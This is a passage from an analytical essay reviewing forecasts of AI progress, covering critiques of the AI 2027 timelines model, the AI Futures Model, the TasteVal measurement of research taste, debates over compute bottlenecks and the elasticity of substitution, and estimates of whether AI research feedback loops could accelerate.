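The preferred version had a different weakness. The group fitted an S-shaped curve to the RE-Bench scores but chose its ceiling beforehand, setting it at 2.0, well above the best human's estimated 1.5. When the ceiling was estimated from the data instead, the curve had almost levelled off already. Lifland reasonably replied that this second fit deserved no weight, because known solutions scored twice as high as its ceiling. Both sides in effect agreed that the ceiling could not be determined from the data. The simulation didn't use the fitted curve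 anyway. It used date ranges entered by Lifland (September 2025 to January 2031) and Jurkovic (August 2025 to November 2026), neither of which matched the fit.

The broadest objection was that eleven data points are too few to support a single forecast. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Six hand-built curves, each with a plausible story behind it, gave arrival times for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year to never. World3's defenders had the same problem with data from before 2020, because several futures fit the same years of growth.

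### What the group conceded

The AI Futures Project first replied in a comment, then published *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* in December 2025. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding errors. The implausible research speed in 2022 came largely from a bug, and fixing it made the median date nine months later. The group also dropped the argument about release delays and accepted that the RE-Bench step fitted badly with the rest of the model. A widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it did not represent the typical run.

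Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, which almost doubled the expected wait from publication. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project called such changes normal in a young field and noted that 30% is still a serious possibility. Both points are fair, but readers in April 2025 could not have told from the published error bars that a few code and modelling fixes would move the median by more than two years.

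The group kept the faster curve and said it should have given that curve more weight than Lifland's original 45%. It defined the horizon relative to people, so an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Critics who find an infinite horizon absurd are usually thinking of how hard tasks are in themselves, and some tasks will always be too hard for any AI. The group also argued that a 2,000-year project requires much the same planning skills as a 1,000-year one, while a two-minute task may require knowledge that a one-minute task doesn't.

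The first argument works if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, but it doesn't show when the horizon's doublings start to speed up. A horizon that doubled steadily until it reached five years and then shot up would also fit the argument. A 2025 update by Lifland already allowed for this by letting the acceleration begin at a randomly chosen horizon, which replaced a single judgement about the curve with a set of probabilities for where it changes. In the discussion under titotal's critique, Lifland admitted that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary", though he found the slower alternative less plausible.

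They also disagreed about whether anybody should use such a model. titotal thought that plans should be robust to extreme uncertainty and that precise forecasts only encourage overconfidence. The AI Futures Project answered with the example of deciding whether to go to law school. The degree costs a lot early and pays off over decades, so either choice implies some view of how soon AI will do legal work. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to reach that point in any of the next thousand years would decide differently from someone who gives some weight to what AI companies expect. This is a good argument for stating probabilities, but it doesn't show how much a model with so many inputs set by judgement improves on those judgements.

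### Where constraining assumptions belong

Other critics complained that a forecast should state its most constraining assumptions first, and that AI 2027 had left some of them in appendices or out of the public text. They saw little use in debating parameter ranges when the shape of the curve, or the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, determines the result.

Lifland replied that the front page called the scenario a best guess, and that the timelines appendix opened with three separate forecasts, one of which had a median of 2032 in the same model. He also denied that the model assumes a software intelligence explosion, since many runs don't contain one. He had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer about inputs set by judgment because he feared that readers unused to such forecasts would then dismiss them altogether. A commenter offered a more radical defence, saying the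 calculations had only checked that the authors' existing view did not conflict with known trends.

That defence is probably close to how the work was done, but it supports the complaint. A plausibility check shows that a date is possible, but a probability curve with percentiles makes the result look like a measurement. Readers would have learned more from a note under the chart that the horizon becomes infinite by construction in about 40% of the runs than from the curve's exact percentiles.

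### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both calculations with one model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which replaces a company's programmers. The model still starts from METR's trend but ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of to the calendar. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if the supply of chips does, and faster if AI speeds up research. The horizon that an automated coder needs is still a matter of judgement.

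Coding is only part of research, and the model represents the rest as "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. An automated coder prepares experiments faster, but the company soon lacks enough chips to run them. Better taste yields more progress per experiment. In the model, AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, starting with the weakest, so the company's average taste improves slowly at first and then faster. The second stage ends when an AI's taste matches the best human researcher's.

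From then on AI improves itself without human help. The model ends at superintelligence, which means that the gap between the AI and the best people is twice the gap between the best people and the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group describes its translation from research skill to skill at everything else as very rough.

The feedback works through the growth equation. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and taste rises with effective compute raised to a power c. In simplified form, with chips and the number of experiments fixed, algorithmic efficiency S follows

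dS/dt = k × S^(1 − β + c)

where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if c is greater than β, in other words if taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. The condition is the earlier one with c in place of λ, so the question of whether AI can replace human researchers has become a question about one exponent. Nobody had measured that exponent when the model appeared, and the group said plainly that only some of its parameters rested on data, while the rest were "intuitive guesses".

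Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, considers the AI Futures Model the best existing model of an intelligence explosion but trusts its takeoff results less than its dates. Lifland adjusts both by judgement. He puts the automated coder later than the model's date, but raises the chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder from 43% to 60%. He raises it mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with unlimited AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

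### Revisions from data and revisions from judgement

The new model's forecast date for full automation of coding was several years later than the previous model's, mostly because of changes to the model's structure. The AI Futures Project said these changes had altered its views more than the new evidence had.

A later revision went the other way. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings. If a doubling takes four months, the milestone comes about six months earlier on the simple trend, with no change in any measurement. By comparison, if METR had found that current systems' horizon was twice as long as expected, the milestone would have come one doubling, or four months, earlier. Kokotajlo may have had good reasons to lower the requirement, such as experience with coding agents, but METR's trend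 doesn't show what horizon on test tasks is enough to replace a programming staff.

A forecast date can change because of new data, such as a shorter measured doubling time, or because of a new assumption, such as a shorter required horizon. The two are easy to confuse because both appear as a new date. Measuring a doubling time still requires choosing which years to fit, and recent events can prompt a new assumption. By 16 August 2026, Kokotajlo's parameters gave a median date for superintelligence of mid-2030, and 51% of the simulations contained a taste-only singularity. A change in the estimated growth of taste could therefore change the forecast substantially.

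### TasteVal

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, the first direct measurement of this growth. They built eight AI research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning existing AI models, and kept the details secret so that no AI system could have seen them. To separate taste from coding, they gave each problem to a pair of AI agents. The Researcher, the system being tested, describes experiments and interprets the results. The Coder, always the same system, writes the code and runs it on a single chip for at most 40 hours of computation.

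They recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem with the same Coder, and used the best attempt as the baseline. A system's compute multiplier is the computation the baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the computation the system needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours for a score that the system reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2, and the system's better taste has the same effect as doubling the chip's speed. This is close to the measure the AI Futures Model needs, since that model also treats taste as a multiplier on experiments.

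The test covered twenty systems. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reached 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best systems' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The acceleration is less certain than the rise itself. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, regardless of the computation used, and these doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period with no significant break. The two measures can differ because scores flatten during a run. If the expert improves only slightly between hour 20 and hour 40, a system that is slightly better throughout can match the expert's final score by hour 20 and get a multiplier of 2. The compute measure is the one that fits the model, but the rapid acceleration appears only on that measure, which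 is a reason for caution about extending it for years.

To use the result in the model, they expressed it as a rate per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. Since December 2025, taste has doubled every 4.6 points, compared with about 8 in Kokotajlo's parameters.

| Result of the model | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
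| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The effect is so large because, in the growth equation, changing only how fast taste doubles can turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and c is 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 15% longer than the last, so progress slows. If taste doubles every 4.6 points instead of every 8, c rises to about 1.4 and each doubling takes 24% less time than the last, so progress accelerates.

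That number has a 95% range of 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the value it replaced. The choice of measurement period matters even more. Before December 2025, taste doubled only every 15.7 points, and in the same illustration that rate would give a c of about 0.4 and a much stronger slowdown. The measurement supports a faster takeoff if the trend of the last ten months holds for the next several years.

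Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculation a naive extrapolation and list its assumptions. One is that skill at choosing research problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves equally fast. Another is that a rate found on one chip applies to experiments on thousands. The tasks also have quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, two systems' multipliers fell by roughly half. Since both fell by similar proportions, messier conditions may affect the growth rate less than the level.

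The study also had an AI review 540 of the systems' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. They all used known methods, sometimes combined or modified. This could mean that progress will slow once the easier improvements run out. But none of the human experts' submissions had a new component either, so the test gives little evidence that AI is less original than people. It may only show that 40 hours on one chip is too little for either to invent much.

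TasteVal improves on a guess by replacing it with a measurement that the researchers can repeat for each new system. Using this measurement in the forecast requires two further assumptions, that taste keeps growing at the measured rate and that it carries over from small experiments to large ones. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their rate in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, again assuming that it carries over.

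### An output that becomes an input

Policy research has started to build on the AI Futures Project's estimates. The group has proposed a ceiling on the risk of existential catastrophe that any company may run, for example 1% per month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both such a ceiling and that AI development will be at most a year late, so that a rival country doesn't catch up.

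In Gan's numerical scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures come from the group. Takeoff here runs from the automated coder to an AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it ends before superintelligence. To keep the most capable AI under the risk ceiling, safety research must cut that AI's monthly risk by a factor of 57. This takes at least 17.2 months if every chip is devoted to safety and safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value. The regulator has 30 months, 18 of takeoff and 12 of permitted delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as the fitted value for anyone to stay within both the risk ceiling and the delay limit.

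This answer depends on takeoff lasting 18 months. If takeoff lasted nine months and the other figures stayed the same, the regulator would have 21 months and the minimum productivity would rise to 82%. If it lasted three months, the regulator would have 15 months, and both promises would be impossible to keep even at the fitted productivity. Gan's general results don't need a particular takeoff path, and the paper states that its scenario uses the group's judgements instead of estimated parameters. But its most quotable numbers, such as a fall in catastrophe risk from 75% to 8% for 13% of customer services over five years, come from that scenario.

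The main policy in Gan's model depends on the supply of chips being exogenous. Under this policy, a company first puts all its chips into safety research, then follows its original development path after a delay. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs an eighth of its chips to do research that would have taken half of them a year earlier, and the rest can go to safety and customers. If investors responded to the pause by buying fewer chips, so that computing power only doubled in that year, the same research would need a quarter of the company's chips.

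In the AI Futures Model, the length of takeoff depends on research taste, chips and the difficulty of finding new ideas, and it varies widely between simulations. Kokotajlo trusts this part of the model least. Gan's policy scenario instead fixes the length at 18 months. If TasteVal's rate proved right, takeoff would probably be much shorter, but the scenario would still use 18 months until somebody changed the figure by hand.

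## Whether AI researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips, 2025

Once AI can do research, a company could add the equivalent of millions of researchers in months, while new chip factories take years to build. These AI researchers would have to share the existing chips for their experiments. In 2025 two research organisations disagreed about how much research could speed up under this constraint, and the first attempt to measure it produced two opposite results.

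### The ceiling on research speed

The limit follows from the CES function, R = [aE^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ). When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as research labour (L) grows. If compute for experiments (E) stays at 1, only the compute term remains, and research speed can never exceed

R_max = a^(1/ρ)

The table assumes equal weights (a = 0.5) and starts both inputs at 1, so research speed also starts at 1.

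| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The last three columns differ little with ten times today's labour, but with unlimited labour they range from less than six times today's speed to no limit. Speed also has no limit when σ is above 1.

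The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At σ = 0.71, it rises from 5.7 to about 10 if compute counts for 40% of research instead of half, and falls to 2.8 if compute counts for two thirds.

### Epoch AI's argument from the rest of the economy

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by speeding up research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out Epoch AI's case against such an explosion at length and replies to it. If experiments and insight are complements, AI researchers can speed up progress only until they run short of compute. Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI research, so Epoch AI looked at other industries. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated in 2014 that σ between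 labour and capital in American manufacturing was about 0.7. Epoch AI thought a value this low would end any software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but the growth equation gives one way to reach it. With chips fixed, progress accelerates only while the elasticity of research speed to labour is greater than 1/r. With equal weights, that elasticity starts at 0.5, so r must exceed 2 for any acceleration. The elasticity then falls as labour becomes plentiful. If σ is 0.71, r is 3 and AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, acceleration stops once efficiency has risen 5.7-fold. For acceleration to continue past a tenfold improvement, r would have to be above 3.5, which is higher than nearly all the estimates from chess, computer vision and similar fields.

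The choice of manufacturing was not unusually pessimistic. A commenter on an earlier report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cited values of σ between labour and capital from 0.45 to 0.87, which put the ceiling between 1.8 and about 100.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. One would expect this if faster chips let researchers try more complex algorithms. But rising investment in computing could have produced the same pattern by paying for more chips and more programmers at the same time.

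### The replies

Forethought first objects to the size of the extrapolation. Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and a software intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. This is a good reason to doubt that the ceiling is exactly 5.7, but it doesn't make a higher ceiling more likely than a lower one.

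Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, tend to rise when economists look at longer periods. A factory that doubles its staff gains little in the next year because the new workers have no machines, but over a decade its managers can redesign production around the larger workforce. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is why Cobb-Douglas, with σ at 1, describes long-run growth well. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. It may take longer, since the AI would have to test which new ways of working succeed, and some of those tests would need the same scarce chips.

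The manufacturing estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers rather than better ones. According to Forethought, eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee, and their median guess was six times. This rests on only eight guesses, but if it is right, σ can't be 0.71, because at that value even unlimited labour would speed progress up by less than six times.

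The most important reply is that researchers need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Since the CES function has constant returns to scale, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ. Acceleration therefore again requires only r > 1.

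Epoch AI had already warned, in its article on returns to software research, that software progress might not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need, in which case the simple model overstates the chance of an explosion. A sceptic can also argue that progress depends on the number of *near-frontier* experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. A better algorithm lets a company train a stronger model on the same chips, but testing ideas at the new frontier still takes the same share of those chips.

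Forethought gives two reasons why AI researchers might make up for a fixed stock of chips. First, they may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. Second, algorithmic progress did not slow down over the previous decade, even though training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments. The second reason is not decisive, because laboratories in 2015 may have had enough chips for more experiments than their few researchers could run. In that case, a shortage of experiments would appear only later.

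The first answer depends on how well small experiments predict what works at scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, a company restricted to small experiments would still make progress but miss the most valuable discoveries. It could avoid the problem for a while by looking for ways to reach the same capability with less compute instead of training larger models.

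Finally, Forethought infers σ from how high the ceiling could plausibly be. It argues that unlimited superhuman researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, so it considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It concludes that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. Forethought states its reasoning openly, but it derives σ from a judgement about the ceiling, which σ was supposed to predict. The CES function adds little here, because a reader who doubts that judgement has no independent evidence about σ.

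AI may also improve by several routes, some of which need few experiments, such as better software around a finished model. Progress would then depend on the least restricted route instead of the average one.

Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which it defines as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, this requires progress to average more than ten times its usual pace. Such an explosion could not happen with σ at 0.71. Forethought says it hardly matters in the early stages whether σ is 0.83 or 1. This slightly understates the difference, because with a thousand times today's labour, research would be three times as fast with σ at 1 as with σ at 0.83.

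### The lone researcher and the abacus

In the forum discussion of these arguments, one reader objected to how both sides used the CES function. The reader imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. That researcher could set both inputs to 1, do the same calculation and conclude that unlimited labour would make research only a few times faster, yet real AI companies are far more than a few times faster than he is. By the same method, a company with today's staff and a single abacus could wrongly conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

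Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, answered that equal weights are right only when neither input is already scarce. Both inputs are clearly valuable today, since AI companies pay very high salaries and their researchers keep asking for more chips. But the lone researcher would have no use for more chips, and a company with only an abacus would gain nothing from another employee.

This removes the paradox. If σ is 0.71 and labour falls to a thousandth of today's level, the same equation gives research at about 0.5% of today's speed, so restoring labour to today's level would make research about 200 times as fast. But the equation also implies that unlimited chips would speed up the reduced workforce by only about a sixth. That is hard to believe, since even a few slow researchers could set up an automated search and let it run. Davidson described a version of this case in which slow-thinking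 aliens staff a company, and called it probably the strongest argument against low substitution. He pointed out that evolution produced intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error with almost no thought.

The reader also pointed out that over 13 years the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If σ were 0.71, spending on compute relative to labour should have fallen by a factor of 40 to 100, but companies spent ever more on chips. Davidson found this compelling and moved further towards a σ above 0.83.

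He thought the objection was much weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number had changed little. On that view, companies have to buy more compute each year just to run the same number of experiments on ever larger models. Whether chips limit research therefore depends on σ and on whether the equation combines labour with compute or with near-frontier experiments.

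### Four laboratories, two equations

In August 2025 Whitfill and Wu published an estimate of σ for AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They could not observe research output, so they inferred σ from what the companies bought. A company that keeps its costs down will shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and it will shift further if the inputs are good substitutes. This gives

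ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/c)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ at 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee, while one with σ at 2.58 uses six times as much.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline equation uses compute and labour as the two inputs. They estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Their second equation replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute used in the company's training runs. The estimate is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is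 useless without extra experiments. When they also allowed for errors in the data, the standard errors rose to 0.66 for the first equation and 0.42 for the second.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a company uses 100 times as much compute per employee. Compute use per employee has risen far more than the price has fallen, which implies a σ of 2. Now suppose the largest training run has also grown 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much, but the company still runs the same number per employee. It has not replaced any of these experiments with labour, which implies a σ of zero.

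| Data used | Compute and labour | Near-frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

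Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, which isn't quite right. With the different compute prices, the baseline estimate of σ falls from above 1 to 0.89, although given the standard error, the true value could still be 1 or slightly more. A σ of 0.89 would cap research at roughly 300 times today's speed, so chips would not hold it back much at first.

The data are thin. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The research compute figures are the weakest, because Whitfill and Wu applied a single ratio to every company in every year. They took it from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

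Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute is a serious problem for the second equation, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate therefore can't show what companies do when that number changes, and Whitfill and Wu admit in a footnote that it could be "badly wrong". The equation's close fit to the data is also weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute appears on both sides.

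A forum commenter also pointed out that this method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about $30 million, when the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that an error of the same proportion everywhere would not change σ, provided it is unrelated to prices. That is correct, but an error this large makes it harder to trust that the proportion stayed the same for ten years.

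Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which equation is right. The baseline equation has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if compute and labour were the correct inputs. For this reason they leaned towards the second equation in the forum discussion, while conceding that both could be wrong.

In Whitfill and Wu's theory, a software intelligence explosion requires r to be above 1 if σ is above 1, and above 2 if σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, growth can become explosive only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. The requirement that β be negative assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. When a commenter pointed out that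 they might, Whitfill and Wu agreed that a σ below 1 would then no longer rule out an explosion in their baseline version. In the near-frontier version, the gain cancels out because better algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier model equally.

### An experiment that could decide it

Past purchases can't show whether researchers can make up for a fixed stock of chips, because compute prices, training runs and staff all changed together. A laboratory could change them separately. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets.

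In a simple design, the laboratory assigns comparable research problems to four groups of teams. One group gets the normal staff and chips, one gets ten times the labour, one gets ten times the chips, and one gets ten times both. The extra labour could be AI agents. After a few months, the laboratory measures how much each group has improved algorithmic efficiency. With equal weights and no duplicated effort, ten times the labour on the same chips would make progress 4.6 times as fast if σ is 2.58, 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1, and no faster if σ is zero.

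The last group is necessary because large teams duplicate work. If ten times the labour produced only twice the progress, the cause could be duplication or a shortage of chips. The last group has ten times the labour and ten times the chips, so chips are no scarcer relative to labour, and any shortfall from tenfold progress is due to duplication alone.

To choose between the two equations, the laboratory would also have to vary the size of the model the teams are trying to improve. Some teams would look for methods that work on a small model, and others, with the same staff and chips, would look for methods that work on a model ten times as large. The model's size makes no difference in the baseline equation, but in the near-frontier equation, making the model ten times as large has the same effect as losing nine tenths of the chips.

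Such a trial would be expensive, since somebody has to test the winning methods on large models. It would also measure short-run substitution, before the teams had learned to work with unusual amounts of labour, so it might underestimate long-run σ. And a tenfold change is far smaller than the thousandfold change that takeoff models assume. But the trial would supply the measurement that both sides lacked, using data from AI research instead of factories.

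### How large and how fast

Even if progress accelerates, it might soon reach the limits of what software can do. Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden estimated the size of a software intelligence explosion in the 2025 simulation *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. It has three main inputs:

- how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over AI research (2 to 32 times, with a central value of 8);
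- the returns to research, r, at that point (0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2);
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace).

The simulation varies all three at once and lets r decline as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten at about 20%. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, which is roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute from chips and algorithms together.

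A simplified version shows where these results come from. It assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and that four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It keeps r constant and leaves out the limits. The table shows how many years of progress, at the recent pace, software alone achieves in the first year.

| Initial speed-up | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
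|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 8 times | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 32 times | 4.3 | 15 | reaches any limit |

With an initial speed-up of 8, software makes more than three years of progress in one year even if r is exactly 1 and the pace never increases. With an initial speed-up of 2, it makes far less than that even if r is 1.2. The chance of making three years of progress in one year therefore depends at least as much on the initial speed-up as on whether r exceeds 1, which most of the debate had been about.

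The simulation uses a Cobb-Douglas function, so scarce chips put no ceiling on the speed-up. Fixed chips affect the result through r instead. Davidson had reached the same central value of r, 1.2, in an earlier forum comment, by starting from an estimate for computer vision and adjusting it several times. One adjustment, for the lack of extra compute for experiments, lowered it from about 4 to about 3. Epoch AI's σ of 0.7 is also incompatible with the central initial speed-up of 8, which is above the ceiling that this σ implies for unlimited labour.

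### Formal models of guessed inputs

A reader of the simulation complained that it was much more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs justified. The paper said that fundamental improvements on the brain's way of learning might make AI 3 to 30 times as efficient. The reader asked why the figure could not be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. Half the inputs to the initial speed-up were guesses by five employees of AI companies. Few people would read all 40 pages, and the reader feared that most would take the equations and the Monte Carlo simulation as a sign that the percentages rested on strong evidence.

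Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it examined each input from several angles. The summary had already called the model "extremely basic" and warned that poor inputs give poor results. He argued that precise equations make the reasoning easier to check and let others put in their own numbers, and that the simulation helped him understand what his own guesses implied.

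In response, he removed the word "exactly" from a statement that the paper showed how big the explosion would be, and added that guesswork significantly influenced the results. He also agreed that his range for the limits of software was probably too narrow.

Davidson's openness about his inputs was useful, since the simplified table could not have been made without them. But the reader's complaint about the limits concerns substance as well as presentation, because the published percentages depend on how wide a range is assumed for the limit. If the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 and 16 years of progress, 40% of the runs can't reach ten years, however fast research goes. If the range extended to 26 years, only 20% would stop short for that reason, and the chance of a very large explosion would rise without any new evidence about AI.

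## Measuring the feedback loop, 2026

Davidson and Houlden took half of their inputs for the initial speed-up from guesses by employees of AI companies. In September and October 2026, others tried to calculate the strength of the feedback loop from published measurements instead. Cunningham and colleagues found it slightly too weak to sustain an acceleration. Tadepalli found it close to the threshold for doing so. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, writing on the blog Noahpinion, thought it would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach that threshold.

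### Three numbers and a threshold

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves the algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and multiplying them gives the strength of the loop. Progress accelerates without more chips or staff if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

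The return to research, r, is estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Assuming that both triple every year gives an r of 1. Research effort should be an average of staff, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by what companies spend on each, but nobody outside the companies knows these weights. The split between staff and experimental compute makes little difference, because each has roughly tripled every year. The weight on inference compute matters more because it has recently grown much faster.

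In simpler models, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, r alone determines the answer because the models assume AI already does all the research. The other two numbers are needed because AI now does only part of it.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past systems, the index rose by 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much as doubling compute, so the response of capability to efficiency is also 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase.

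The response of research effort is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives

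1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the index rises by 4.5 points, so research effort grows about 1.5-fold. With r at 1, however, maintaining the pace of progress takes twice the effort, so progress slows. To keep the pace steady, each index point would have to add about 15% to research effort. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to be about 15% more productive with the newer system.

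The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain it is based on is very likely an overestimate, and that gain covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and they expect the effect to be growing, so the recent gain per point could be larger. For example, if research became 1.4 times as productive over the first eight points and reached four times over the next eight, the recent gain would be 14% per point.

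Jaffe and Sherburn's measurement of growth in research taste also suggests a higher figure. Taste has doubled every 4.6 index points since December 2025. If doubling taste has the same effect as doubling research effort, the strength of the loop is 0.98. Their 95% range for the doubling interval, 3.1 to 8.8 points, gives a strength of 0.5 to 1.5.

### If algorithms improve tenfold a year

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates. The table shows the result of putting each estimate into their equation while keeping everything else the same. Only the result for the threefold gain appears in their paper, and the others are calculated from the equation.

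| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Strength of the loop | Gain in research effort per index point needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 0.2 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest scale) | 0.83 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 1 | 0.6 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (pretraining and later stages) | 1.14 | 0.7 | 13% |
| 10-fold (pretraining and later stages) | 2.1 | 1.2 | 7% |

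If the yearly gain is tenfold, as Anson Ho estimated in work published with Epoch AI in February 2026, the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Below a yearly gain of about 6.5-fold, which is well within the range of published estimates, the loop is too weak to do so.

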